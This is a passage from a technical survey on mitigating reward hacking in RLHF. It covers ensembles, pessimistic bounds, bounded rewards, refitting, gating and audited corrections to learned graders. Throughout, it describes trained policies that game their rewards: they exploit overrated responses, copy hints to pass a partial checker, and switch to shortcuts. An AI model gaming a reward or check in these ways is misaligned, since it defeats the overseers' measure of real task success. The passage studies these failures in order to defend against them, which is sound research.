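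Coste and colleagues used Gao's gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned ones. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, the gain was about 75%. Overoptimisation did not occur with either conservative rule in these tests, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

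In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced gold reward. The ensemble thus let the policy move further from its starting point without overoptimisation.

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining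 seed agreed much more often, so an ensemble of them was less diverse than it appeared.

In best-of-N on a summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with one that didn't. However, even the more diverse ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same habit:

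| Training goal | What the policy learned from the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list format rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data |
| Good summaries | Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages |
| Factually consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then disagree little where a warning would be most useful.

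Taking the lowest score also requires the ensemble members' scores to have a similar baseline. Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so one member may score every response lower merely because its constant is lower. The minimum is then always that member's score, and the other members have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair near zero.

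A simple formula shows what an ensemble can and can't repair. If each member's error has a shared part b and an independent part with standard deviation s, the root-mean-square error of the mean of n members is

√(b² + s²/n).

Suppose the reward models in an ensemble share a bias b, and each also has an independent error with standard deviation s. The root-mean-square error of the average of n models is then √(b² + s²/n). With b = 0.5 and s = 1, this error falls from 1.12 for one model to 0.67 for five, and it never falls below 0.5. Disagreement between the models measures only s. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. If the models are right on average, gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. If they share a bias, it approaches the gold reward of a policy trained on the biased mean.

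Other ways of reducing variance have the same limit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, more flexible preference model to make the fitted reward less sensitive to the sample. On one dialogue data set, judges preferred the resulting responses to the baselines' 77% to 81% of the time, but the loss from misspecification is unchanged in the paper's theorem.

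Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes work that gives several scoring layers one shared network, trains small add-on modules instead of whole models, or averages the parameters of several reward models into one. These variants take less compute than training separate networks, but sharing more of the network probably makes it more likely that the members will make the same errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), which reviews the alternatives, reports that ensembles are still the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

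### Scoring by a lower bound

Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism. A more systematic version replaces each policy's learned reward with a lower bound on its true reward. Call the bound r_low(π), and let π_low be the policy for which it is highest. Then

r(π*) − r(π_low) ≤ r(π*) − r_low(π_low) ≤ r(π*) − r_low(π*).

The first step holds because r_low never exceeds the true reward, and the second because π_low has the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the best policy. This limit doesn't depend on how much the trained policy is overestimated, which is the error that makes exploitation harmful.

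Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how to calculate such a bound when the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. Their method first finds the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable, which is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. Apart from a small term that stabilises the calculation, it then scores a policy by

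θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f · √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)).

Here φ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is the feature vector of some common response used as a baseline. The matrix Σ records which feature differences the comparisons have tested. The square root is large for a policy that relies on rarely tested differences. The factor f shrinks like √(d/n) as the number of comparisons n grows.

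A small example shows how the maximum-likelihood fit can fail. Suppose B has a true reward of 1, and A and D each have a true reward of 0. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, D wins that comparison with a probability of 0.27. When it does, the fit puts D above B by as much as the limits on the weights allow, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward never chooses B. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.27, however large n is. A valid lower bound can't put D above its true reward of 0, while the bound for B approaches 1 as comparisons with A accumulate, so the pessimistic policy chooses B once n is large enough.

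Zhu and colleagues prove the general result using an example with four possible responses. The policy trained on the plain fit has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret falls like 1/√n. They also prove that, when the data cover the best policy well, no method can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor.

Without that coverage the guarantee is weak, and the policy may avoid the best response because nobody compared it. The factor f also grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, because comparisons between responses of very different quality provide little information. For rewards up to 5 in size, f can be about 38 times as large as for rewards near zero. The proof also assumes that the features can express the true reward exactly, which rules out misspecification. The calculation may not carry over to a neural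 network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the KL penalty is a rough form of pessimism.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to neural reward models in best-of-N. They freeze the reward model and train a second, smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce its internal state on ordinary responses from the policy. The predictor should do this well for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones. If h is the reward model's internal state for a response and p is the predictor's output, the new score is

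r̂(x, y) − c · ‖p(x, y) − h(x, y)‖².

Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels, and scoring a response takes about twice as much compute as before. The researchers call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

They tested caution on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The predictor learned only from the school math problems in GSM8K. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of draws up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512:

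| Test set | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also beat the reward model's best result. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. This supports a narrower conclusion than the GSM8K result does, namely that when a reward model is bad enough, almost any sensible rule that ignores it does better.

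A predictor that reproduced the reward model's internal states more accurately was worse at selecting answers, because it also reproduced them well for unusual responses. It selected correct answers 80.2% of the time at 512 draws, compared with 82.2% for the less accurate predictor. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

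Part of the penalty's gain may come from a preference for the expected format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the required answer line first among 1,000 responses. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and raised a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th place to first. The penalty also cannot identify a rare correct answer when the policy usually gives the same wrong one.

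All these methods depend on uncertainty being large where the reward model's errors are large. Singha (2026) states this assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* and lowers rewards wherever value estimates or annotators disagree. This cut exploitation by up to 93.6% in tests with small grid worlds and simulated robots. The assumption failed in language models when the reward models in Eisenstein's ensembles all overrated list-format answers, so uncertainty was low even though the scores were wrong.

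### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Worst-case training doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each response. It needs only the correlation ρ between learned and true reward on the reference policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues used this number to set the strength of a penalty. Their method maximises

E_π[r̂] − s · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where s is the standard deviation of r̂ under the reference policy. A perfect correlation removes the penalty.

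Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function R whose correlation with r̂ is ρ and choose the policy that does best in the worst case:

max over π of (min over R of E_π[R]).

To find the minimum, rescale r̂ and R so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the rescaled learned reward r̃. Every candidate R then has the form

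R = ρ · r̃ + √(1 − ρ²) · u,

where u also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with r̃. The worst u is lowest on the responses that training has made more common. The variance of the probability ratio π/π_ref is χ², and r̃ accounts for E_π[r̃]² of it. Because u is uncorrelated with r̃, it can use only the rest. The objective becomes

ρ · E_π[r̃] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r̃]²).

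If the true reward has correlation ρ with r̂, this expression is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations.

On the South African prompt, where ρ is 0.93, the best policy under this objective gives B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. Its true reward is 0.98, compared with at most 0.63 under the KL penalty. The policy includes some C as a hedge, because C scores very highly under some rewards with the same correlation. The same policy is best for any assumed correlation between 0 and about 0.97. But if a developer assumes 0.98, the best policy under the objective gives C every time. The method also looks better in this example than it would with a language model, because three responses allow only two possible choices of u. A language model can give a vast number of responses, which makes the worst case much worse.

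Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose control, a tomato-watering game and RLHF. For RLHF, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the learned reward and an 8-billion-parameter model the true one. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are partly expected, because Liu and colleagues' method optimises the worst-case reward. In the RLHF task, using an ensemble of reward models improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

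In practice, developers have to estimate π/π_ref with another network, which learns to tell the two policies' outputs apart. Training this network more thoroughly also improved the older method. A more basic problem is that nobody can measure ρ without true rewards. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ.

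### Limiting the reward itself

If extremely high scores are usually errors, a developer can make them worth little. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the learned reward with

σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to y_ref. A response that scores 1 above y_ref earns 0.73, one that scores 5 above it earns 0.993, and one that scores 10 above it earns 0.99995. Ordinary improvements still pay, but pushing a high score higher adds almost nothing.

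On the South African prompt, with A as y_ref, C's lead over B shrinks from 4 to 0.26, while B's lead over A shrinks only from 1 to 0.23. If the developer adjusts β to the new scale, true reward can now reach 0.86. But the new reward still ranks the responses in the same order, so the policy will again favor C if the penalty is weak enough.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its responses with those of the starting policy, correcting for length:

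| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its mean | 0% |
| Average of several reward models' parameters | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% |

Bounding the reward is evidently not enough on its own. With clipping, the win rate collapsed to 0.1%, perhaps because the clipping limits rise as the policy's scores rise. Stopping earlier would probably have avoided this. The sigmoid makes the timing less critical. Win rate stayed high around the point where the training reward levelled off, so a developer can use that plateau as a signal to stop.

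Some of the sigmoid's benefit comes from steadier training and has little to do with exploitation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a group-based algorithm without a critic, so the 70.8% probably overstates what developers who use such algorithms would gain.

### Refitting as the policy changes

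The methods above all use a fixed set of comparisons. Refitting adds new comparisons during training. Developers collect labels on the current policy's responses, update the reward model and continue training. RLHF researchers did this as early as 2017, and Ackermann and colleagues give its cost as the reason for using a KL penalty instead.

New labels are much more informative when the labeled responses come from a policy that has begun to exploit the reward model. On the South African prompt, a sample from the reference policy needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including C. After training at β = 0.5, two responses are enough. If the new labels correct C's score to −1, a policy retrained with the same β gives B 88% of the time and almost never gives C.

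One can describe this procedure as a game in which the policy searches for the reward model's errors and the reward model learns from what it finds. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analyse such a game for learned simulators, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Applied to a reward model, their objective is

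min over r̂ of (max over π of |E_π[r] − E_π[r̂]|).

The inner maximum is the largest gap between true and learned reward that any allowed policy can produce. If that gap is at most e, the policy that maximises r̂ has a regret of at most 2e, by the regret bound from the previous section. With a single prompt and no restriction on the policies, e is the largest error on any response, which no developer can realistically make small. Restricting the game to policies that training could reach gives a more realistic goal, because errors that affect only other policies no longer count. Ordinary fitting instead minimises the average error on the comparison data.

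Dann and colleagues prove that the average gap over many rounds vanishes if the simulator learns well enough from earlier policies. They also prove that finding the most damaging policy is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. In their experiments on physical control, training data chosen this way reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They did not test language, but the theory may help explain why Wolf and colleagues got better results by keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds. A model trained only on data from the latest policy can lose the corrections it learned earlier.

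An ordinary RLHF policy exposes responses that the reward model overrates, but not those it underrates, because the policy learns to avoid them. Nobody labels the underrated responses, so those errors remain. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of responses whose feature differences earlier comparisons have tested least, which could reveal some underrated responses.

Fresh comparisons also repeat any bias the raters share, and the policy can find new exploits once the old ones are corrected, as happened with Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model.

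### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what a developer has to believe about the reward model's errors:

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Errors grow with distance from the reference policy | Real improvements that lie far away | Exploits close to the reference policy |
| Gradient penalty | Exploits are sharp peaks in the learned reward | A second gradient at each step | Errors over broad, flat regions |
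| Ensemble | Reward models make different errors | Several models to train and run | Errors that all members share |
| Lower bound from comparisons | Known features express the true reward, and the data cover good responses | Good responses that the data miss | Misspecification |
| Caution | Good responses look familiar | A small extra network and more scoring time | Familiar but wrong responses |
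| Worst case over correlated rewards | The correlation with the true reward is known | An extra network to estimate probability ratios | How to find the correlation |
| Bounded reward | Very high scores are mostly errors | One reference response per prompt | The ranking of responses, which stays wrong |
| Refitting | New labels are accurate | New labels in every round | Errors in the labels, and underrated responses |

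Developers can combine most of these methods, as Coste and colleagues did with ensembles and a KL penalty. But nearly all of them have a setting that controls how cautious training is, and researchers have often used the true reward to choose it. For each method in their main comparison, Coste and colleagues picked the KL penalty that gave the best final performance, measured with the gold model. Laidlaw and colleagues' method used the true reward to choose ρ. A developer without any trusted scores has to guess these settings and will probably get smaller gains than the published ones. A few hundred trusted judgements would help to set them, though that is far too few to train on.

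## How can a trusted grader be combined with a learned one, and does it work?

A trusted grader that can't supply the whole reward can still supply part of it, and how best to use it depends on its limits. Some graders, such as a program that looks for the right name in an answer, can grade every response but check too little of what matters. Others, such as a careful expert, can judge everything that matters but only in a small share of the responses.

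### Four designs

Let g be 1 if the trusted grader passes a response and 0 if it fails it. Developers can combine g with the learned reward r̂ in at least four ways:

- a weighted sum, λg + (1 − λ)r̂, where the mixing weight λ is the trusted grader's share
- a gate, g · σ(r̂), which counts the learned score only if the response passes (the logistic function σ keeps that score between 0 and 1)
- random audits, Zg + (1 − Z)r̂, where Z is 1 for a randomly chosen fraction q of the responses and 0 for the rest, so that the trusted verdict replaces the learned score in an audit
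- an audit correction, r̂ + (Z/q)(g − r̂), which keeps the learned score and adds an enlarged correction in an audit

On the South African prompt, with λ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the three responses earn these average rewards:

| Design | A (correct, bare) | B (correct, helpful) | C (wrong, overrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gate | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 |
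| Random audits | 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Audit correction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, C still has the highest weighted sum. B overtakes it only when λ exceeds 0.8. At λ = 0.9, B scores 1, A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.5, so the true reward approaches 1 as the KL penalty weakens, instead of peaking at 0.63. But if the reward model had scored C at 50, λ would have to exceed 0.98. A guarantee has been proven in contract theory for a closely related mixture, and the λ required for a reward model depends on the size of its errors.

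Weighted sums are popular because they are easy to extend. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) subtracts two rule-based penalties from a reward for correct answers to medical multiple-choice questions. One applies when the policy states the answer at the start instead of reasoning, and the other when it writes too much before the marked reasoning section. The developer has to tune a separate weight for each part.

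With the gate, a failed response gets zero reward however high its learned score is, so λ doesn't need to be large. The learned score must never be negative, though. Without σ, a correct response with a learned reward of −2 would get less than a wrong one. The gate also doesn't prevent exploitation among the responses that pass. If a fourth response gave the right name followed by 900 words of padding, and the reward model scored padding highly, the response would get that high score in full.

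Auditing a random fraction q of responses uses the trusted grader less often than a weighted sum does, but gives the same average reward as a weighted sum with λ = q. A developer would therefore have to audit more than 80% of responses to bring C's average reward below B's. Penalizing failed audits requires fewer of them. If each failed audit subtracts F from the reward, C receives 5 − qF on average, so with q = 0.1 any penalty above 40 puts it below B. Rarer audits need larger penalties, and the developer has to know how much the exploit gains to choose one. The audit correction sets the penalty automatically by measuring the reward model's error in each audit and dividing it by q.

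### How the audit correction works

The grader audits each response with probability q, whatever the response contains. Z/q therefore has a mean of 1, and the average corrected reward of a response is

r̂ + (g − r̂) = g.

This holds for any r̂, however wrong. The learned reward affects only the noise. For a given response, the variance of the corrected reward is

((1 − q)/q) · (g − r̂)².

The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 when the grader audits half the responses, 9 when it audits one in ten, and 99 when it audits one in a hundred. For B, where r̂ and g agree, there is no noise. For C, where they differ by 5, the standard deviation is 15 at q = 0.1 and about 50 at q = 0.01. Averaging this down to a standard error of 1 takes 225 copies of C at q = 0.1 and 2,475 at q = 0.01. Both involve between 22 and 25 audits, so auditing less often requires more responses but hardly more audits. A better reward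 model reduces the number of audits needed. If the error were 0.5 instead of 5, a hundredth as many would be enough.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator and have long used it to correct easily collected measurements with a few that are harder to collect. The closest published use in reinforcement learning from imperfect feedback seems to be in Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where the flawed grader is a program that accepts or rejects answers. They divide each error an audit finds by the audit probability, which gives the same formula with the program's verdict as r̂.

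Two difficulties arise with a language model. The correction removes everything that the trusted grader can't see. In the table, A and B both earn 1, although the reward model had correctly preferred B. The design therefore suits a grader that is expensive but complete. For a grader that is both expensive and narrow, a developer can correct towards the gate instead, with the reward

σ(r̂) · (1 − (Z/q)(1 − g)).

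Its average is g · σ(r̂), so B still scores higher than A on average. With q = 0.1, a response that fails an audit earns −9σ(r̂), and every other response earns σ(r̂).

The training algorithm can also undo the correction. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a group contains four copies of B and four of C, with q = 0.1. An audited C gets a reward of 5 + 10 · (0 − 5) = −45. But in 66% of such groups the grader audits no C, so every C has an advantage of 1 and every B an advantage of −1. When the grader audits one C, the −45 also raises the standard deviation, so that C's advantage is only −2.6, and the other three copies of C still have higher advantages than B. Averaged over all possible audits, C's advantage is +0.55, so training would reinforce the exploit even though its average reward is right. Without the division, C's average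 advantage is −0.5. Developers who use this correction should therefore drop the division or apply the correction to the gradient separately, as Moya and colleagues do.

### Why a simple sum drifts towards the easier reward

The weighted sum has a problem even when neither grader makes mistakes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies training with two rewards that each measure something real, such as correctness and brevity, when one is much easier to earn.

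Their model has three kinds of behaviour. One earns nothing. A shortcut, such as a bare guess, always earns the easy reward and is correct with probability η. A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it never earns the easy reward, and it is correct with probability ρ. If correctness is worth 1 and the easy reward is worth w, the average rewards are:

- shortcut: w + η
- serious attempt: η(1 + w) + (1 − η)ρ

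Subtracting the first from the second gives

(1 − η)(ρ − w).

The serious attempt therefore earns more reward than the shortcut only if w is below ρ. In a simple sum w is 1, so the shortcut earns more unless serious attempts always succeed. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut earns 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01, even though the shortcut is correct 10% of the time and the serious attempt 91%.

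Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with average updates then moves entirely to the shortcut, whatever the starting policy. The result covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. The decline can come late. In a calculation that starts with 45% serious attempts and 5% shortcuts, the policy first makes more serious attempts, because they are more common and usually earn reward. It then switches, and after about 10,000 updates it takes the shortcut 99% of the time. If true reward is 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the policy ends with a true reward of 0.19, although serious attempts alone would have earned 0.83. For other values the switch takes a million updates, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a training run of normal length will reach it.

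How far w must be lowered depends on the prompt, because ρ varies between prompts. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity make w one ninth, which is safe on problems where serious attempts succeed more than 11% of the time but unsafe on harder ones. A weight that works for one model can fail for a weaker model on the same problems.

The threshold w < ρ is exact for plain policy gradients and for the variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For standard GRPO, Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight numerically, for the case η = 0:

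| Success rate ρ | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none down to 0.001 |

GRPO is more robust on easy problems and much less robust on hard ones, again because it divides by the standard deviation. If none of the eight responses in a group solves the problem and two are brief, the rewards are w, w and six zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so each brief response has an advantage of 1.73 whether w is 1 or 0.001. Most groups on hard problems look like this, so a small weight gives no protection there.

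### What gating achieves

Li and colleagues' remedy is a gate that pays for correctness alone and adds a bonus for the other reward. If a is 1 when a response earns the easy reward and 0 otherwise, the combined reward is

g · (1 + ca)/(1 + c),

where c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, as in their experiments, a wrong response earns 0, a correct one ½, and a correct and brief one 1. In the same three-behaviour model, they prove that training moves to serious attempts from any start, for any positive c, as long as ρ is above zero.

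They tested this on hard math problems with two Qwen3 models, training each for 500 steps of 256 responses. One experiment rewarded correct answers and answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, the second reward was a deliberate flaw that paid for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The table gives pass@4, the share of test problems that the policy solves in at least one of four attempts:

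| Reward | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion | Negative answers, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Simple sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When brevity was simply added to the reward, both policies stopped reasoning and wrote answers of about nine tokens, which were occasionally right. (The larger model probably scored low before training because of the 512-token limit, since its answers averaged 497 tokens.) With the gate, the larger model kept most of its accuracy, and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

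The 0.9 and 0.1 weighting was safe for the larger model with the negative-answer flaw but failed in the other three cases, so one successful run proves little about whether a weighting is safe in general. When the researchers tried several weights on the smaller model with the same flaw, it ended up giving nearly 100% negative answers at every weight, and the lower weights only delayed this.

The gate also worked when the policies wrote programs and earned extra reward for speed. With the simple sum, the smaller model learned to write fast but incorrect programs, and its pass@4 fell to 0.096. With the gate, its pass@4 reached 0.355, slightly above the 0.325 from rewarding correctness alone. Results were similar on two Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, for the combinations tested.

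These experiments support gating when the trusted grader can check every response. In all of them, the trusted reward was correctness, which a program checked. The other reward was also a simple rule, such as a length limit, rather than a learned reward model. The experiments show that an exact check that takes little compute can keep a second reward under control, but they don't test whether a gate stops a policy from exploiting errors in how a reward model scores correct answers.

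Li and colleagues propose a way to choose which reward to trust when developers don't already know. They train a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and trust the reward that moves its policy least from the starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. In their tests, this method always selected correctness, and the other reward moved its policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But they acknowledge that a reward that changes a policy little isn't necessarily right. A developer who has a proof checker doesn't need the procedure.

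A gate has to reward a correct response even when the learned score is low. Li and colleagues also tried giving credit only to responses that earned both rewards. When one of those rewards was for brevity, this did no better than the simple sum, at 0.142 and 0.219. A long correct solution earned nothing, so a lucky guess became the easiest way to earn reward.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gates a learned reward by multiplying the result of a check by the score of a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that a person wrote the response. The average reward is the share of responses that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score of those that do. The paper takes the second average over all responses, which is equivalent only if passing and style are unrelated. The discriminator's score is always above 0, so any passing response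 earns some reward. The discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest passing responses, so a habit that the policy overuses soon becomes a sign of machine authorship and stops raising the reward.

In the bug-fixing experiment, a policy trained only on unit tests learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Training with the gate raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, matching training on the tests alone, and kept edits about as small as human ones. Training with only the discriminator kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

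A learned grader can also help when the checker is flawed, because the human examples it learns from contain information that the checker lacks. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, a policy trained on the checker alone ended up exploiting it, while the gated reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation. This works only if the task has plenty of human examples and the exploit looks different from them.

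### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the task, a developer can't replace audits by studying the training run, however closely. In their setting, a fixed program grades each response, accepting every correct one but also some wrong ones.

Suppose the program accepts two answers, X and Y. In one possible world X is correct and Y is wrong, and in another it is the other way round. Training uses only the program's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds. With the same random choices, the policy therefore writes the same responses, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates. The complete record of prompts, responses, probabilities and gradients is identical, however long the run lasts. Three limits follow:

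- The record can't show whether wrong acceptances exist, because it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.
- Any method that labels X from the record gives the same label in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. A method that guesses at random has an error rate of at least 50% in one of the worlds.
- No method based on the record can guarantee to make wrong accepted answers rarer without making correct ones rarer. In the first world Y would have to become less likely and X at least as likely as before, and in the second world the reverse.

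The same reasoning applies to a frozen reward model if developers collect no new judgements during training. It also applies to the KL penalty and the gradient penalty, since neither depends on which answers are correct. A KL penalty can still limit the damage. At a divergence of 0.02, the probability of a wrong accepted answer can change by at most 10 percentage points, though the penalty doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

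These limits apply to guarantees that must hold in every possible world, but a developer who knows something about the task can rule some worlds out. For example, if correct proofs never cite a theorem that doesn't exist, searching for invented theorems will find some of the errors. Ensembles and familiarity scores rely on such assumptions, which is why they work on some tasks and fail on others.

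Equal rewards for X and Y do not keep the two equally common, either. In the simplest case, with one correct accepted answer, one wrong accepted answer and one rejected answer, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct grows at the rate

(1 − p) · (p_wrong − p_correct),

where p is the total probability of acceptance. Whichever accepted answer is already more common gains on the other. In a larger simulation with shared features, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When it was 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. When it was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, it fell from the beginning.

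### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues use the trusted grader to audit a fraction q of the answers that the learned grader accepts. From these audits, they estimate the gradient h, the direction in the policy's parameters that increases the probability of wrong accepted answers fastest. They weight each wrong answer they find by 1/q to account for those they didn't audit. Subtracting h from the policy update makes wrong accepted answers less likely, but it may also make correct answers less likely because they depend on the same parameters.

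To avoid this, the researchers also estimate the gradient a of the acceptance probability and remove the part of h that points along it:

v = h − (a · h/‖a‖²) · a.

They then subtract a multiple of v from the ordinary update, a step they call projected audit correction. Since v is at right angles to a, the correction doesn't change the probability of acceptance to first order. Any probability it takes from wrong accepted answers therefore goes to correct ones. The correction reduces wrong answers only if it outweighs the push towards them from the program's rewards. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover all wrong accepted answers.

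The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, and an artificial task. The policy had to replace six digits with two digits each, following a table, but the program checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Each run lasted 20 rounds of 16 responses, or 320 in all. The table shows averages over five runs:

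| Training | Accepted | Correct | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| GRPO on the program's verdicts | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Projected correction, auditing every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| Projected correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |
| Unprojected correction, auditing every accepted response | 99.7% | 98.4% | not given |
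| Unprojected correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 96.1% | not given |

Seventy-two audits were enough to turn near-total failure into near-total success. The projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. It sped up learning, since accuracy after five rounds of full auditing was 85% with it and 66% without it, but the simpler correction reached a slightly higher final accuracy.

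The task was easy to audit because it had one dominant exploit, which the policy had already learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. The first few audits were therefore bound to find it. A rare exploit takes longer to find. If each step has a batch of 512 responses and the grader audits 1% of them, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the responses will appear in an audit about once every 195 steps. Once the exploit has grown to 5%, it will appear about once every four steps.

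The experiment also doesn't compare the correction with a policy trained only on the trusted verdicts. With full auditing, the correction used 293 of these verdicts, and grading all 320 responses directly would have taken only 27 more. The correction substantially reduces grading only when the grader audits a fraction of the responses, and even there the researchers didn't compare it with other ways of using the same 72 audits.

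### When the second grader is another language model

For counselling and story writing there is no program to check the result, and experts are too slow. Baldo and colleagues, who documented the habits of policies trained on these tasks, used a language model as the second grader. Their reward is

r̂(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of listed habits that the response shows).

The list changes during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their learned scores. It looks for habits that several high-scoring responses share and adds a description of at most one new habit to the list. A smaller language model then checks every response against the whole list. A habit leaves the list when the sampled responses no longer show it. All this happens without interrupting training.

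| Benchmark | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, last quarter | With penalties, peak | With penalties, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
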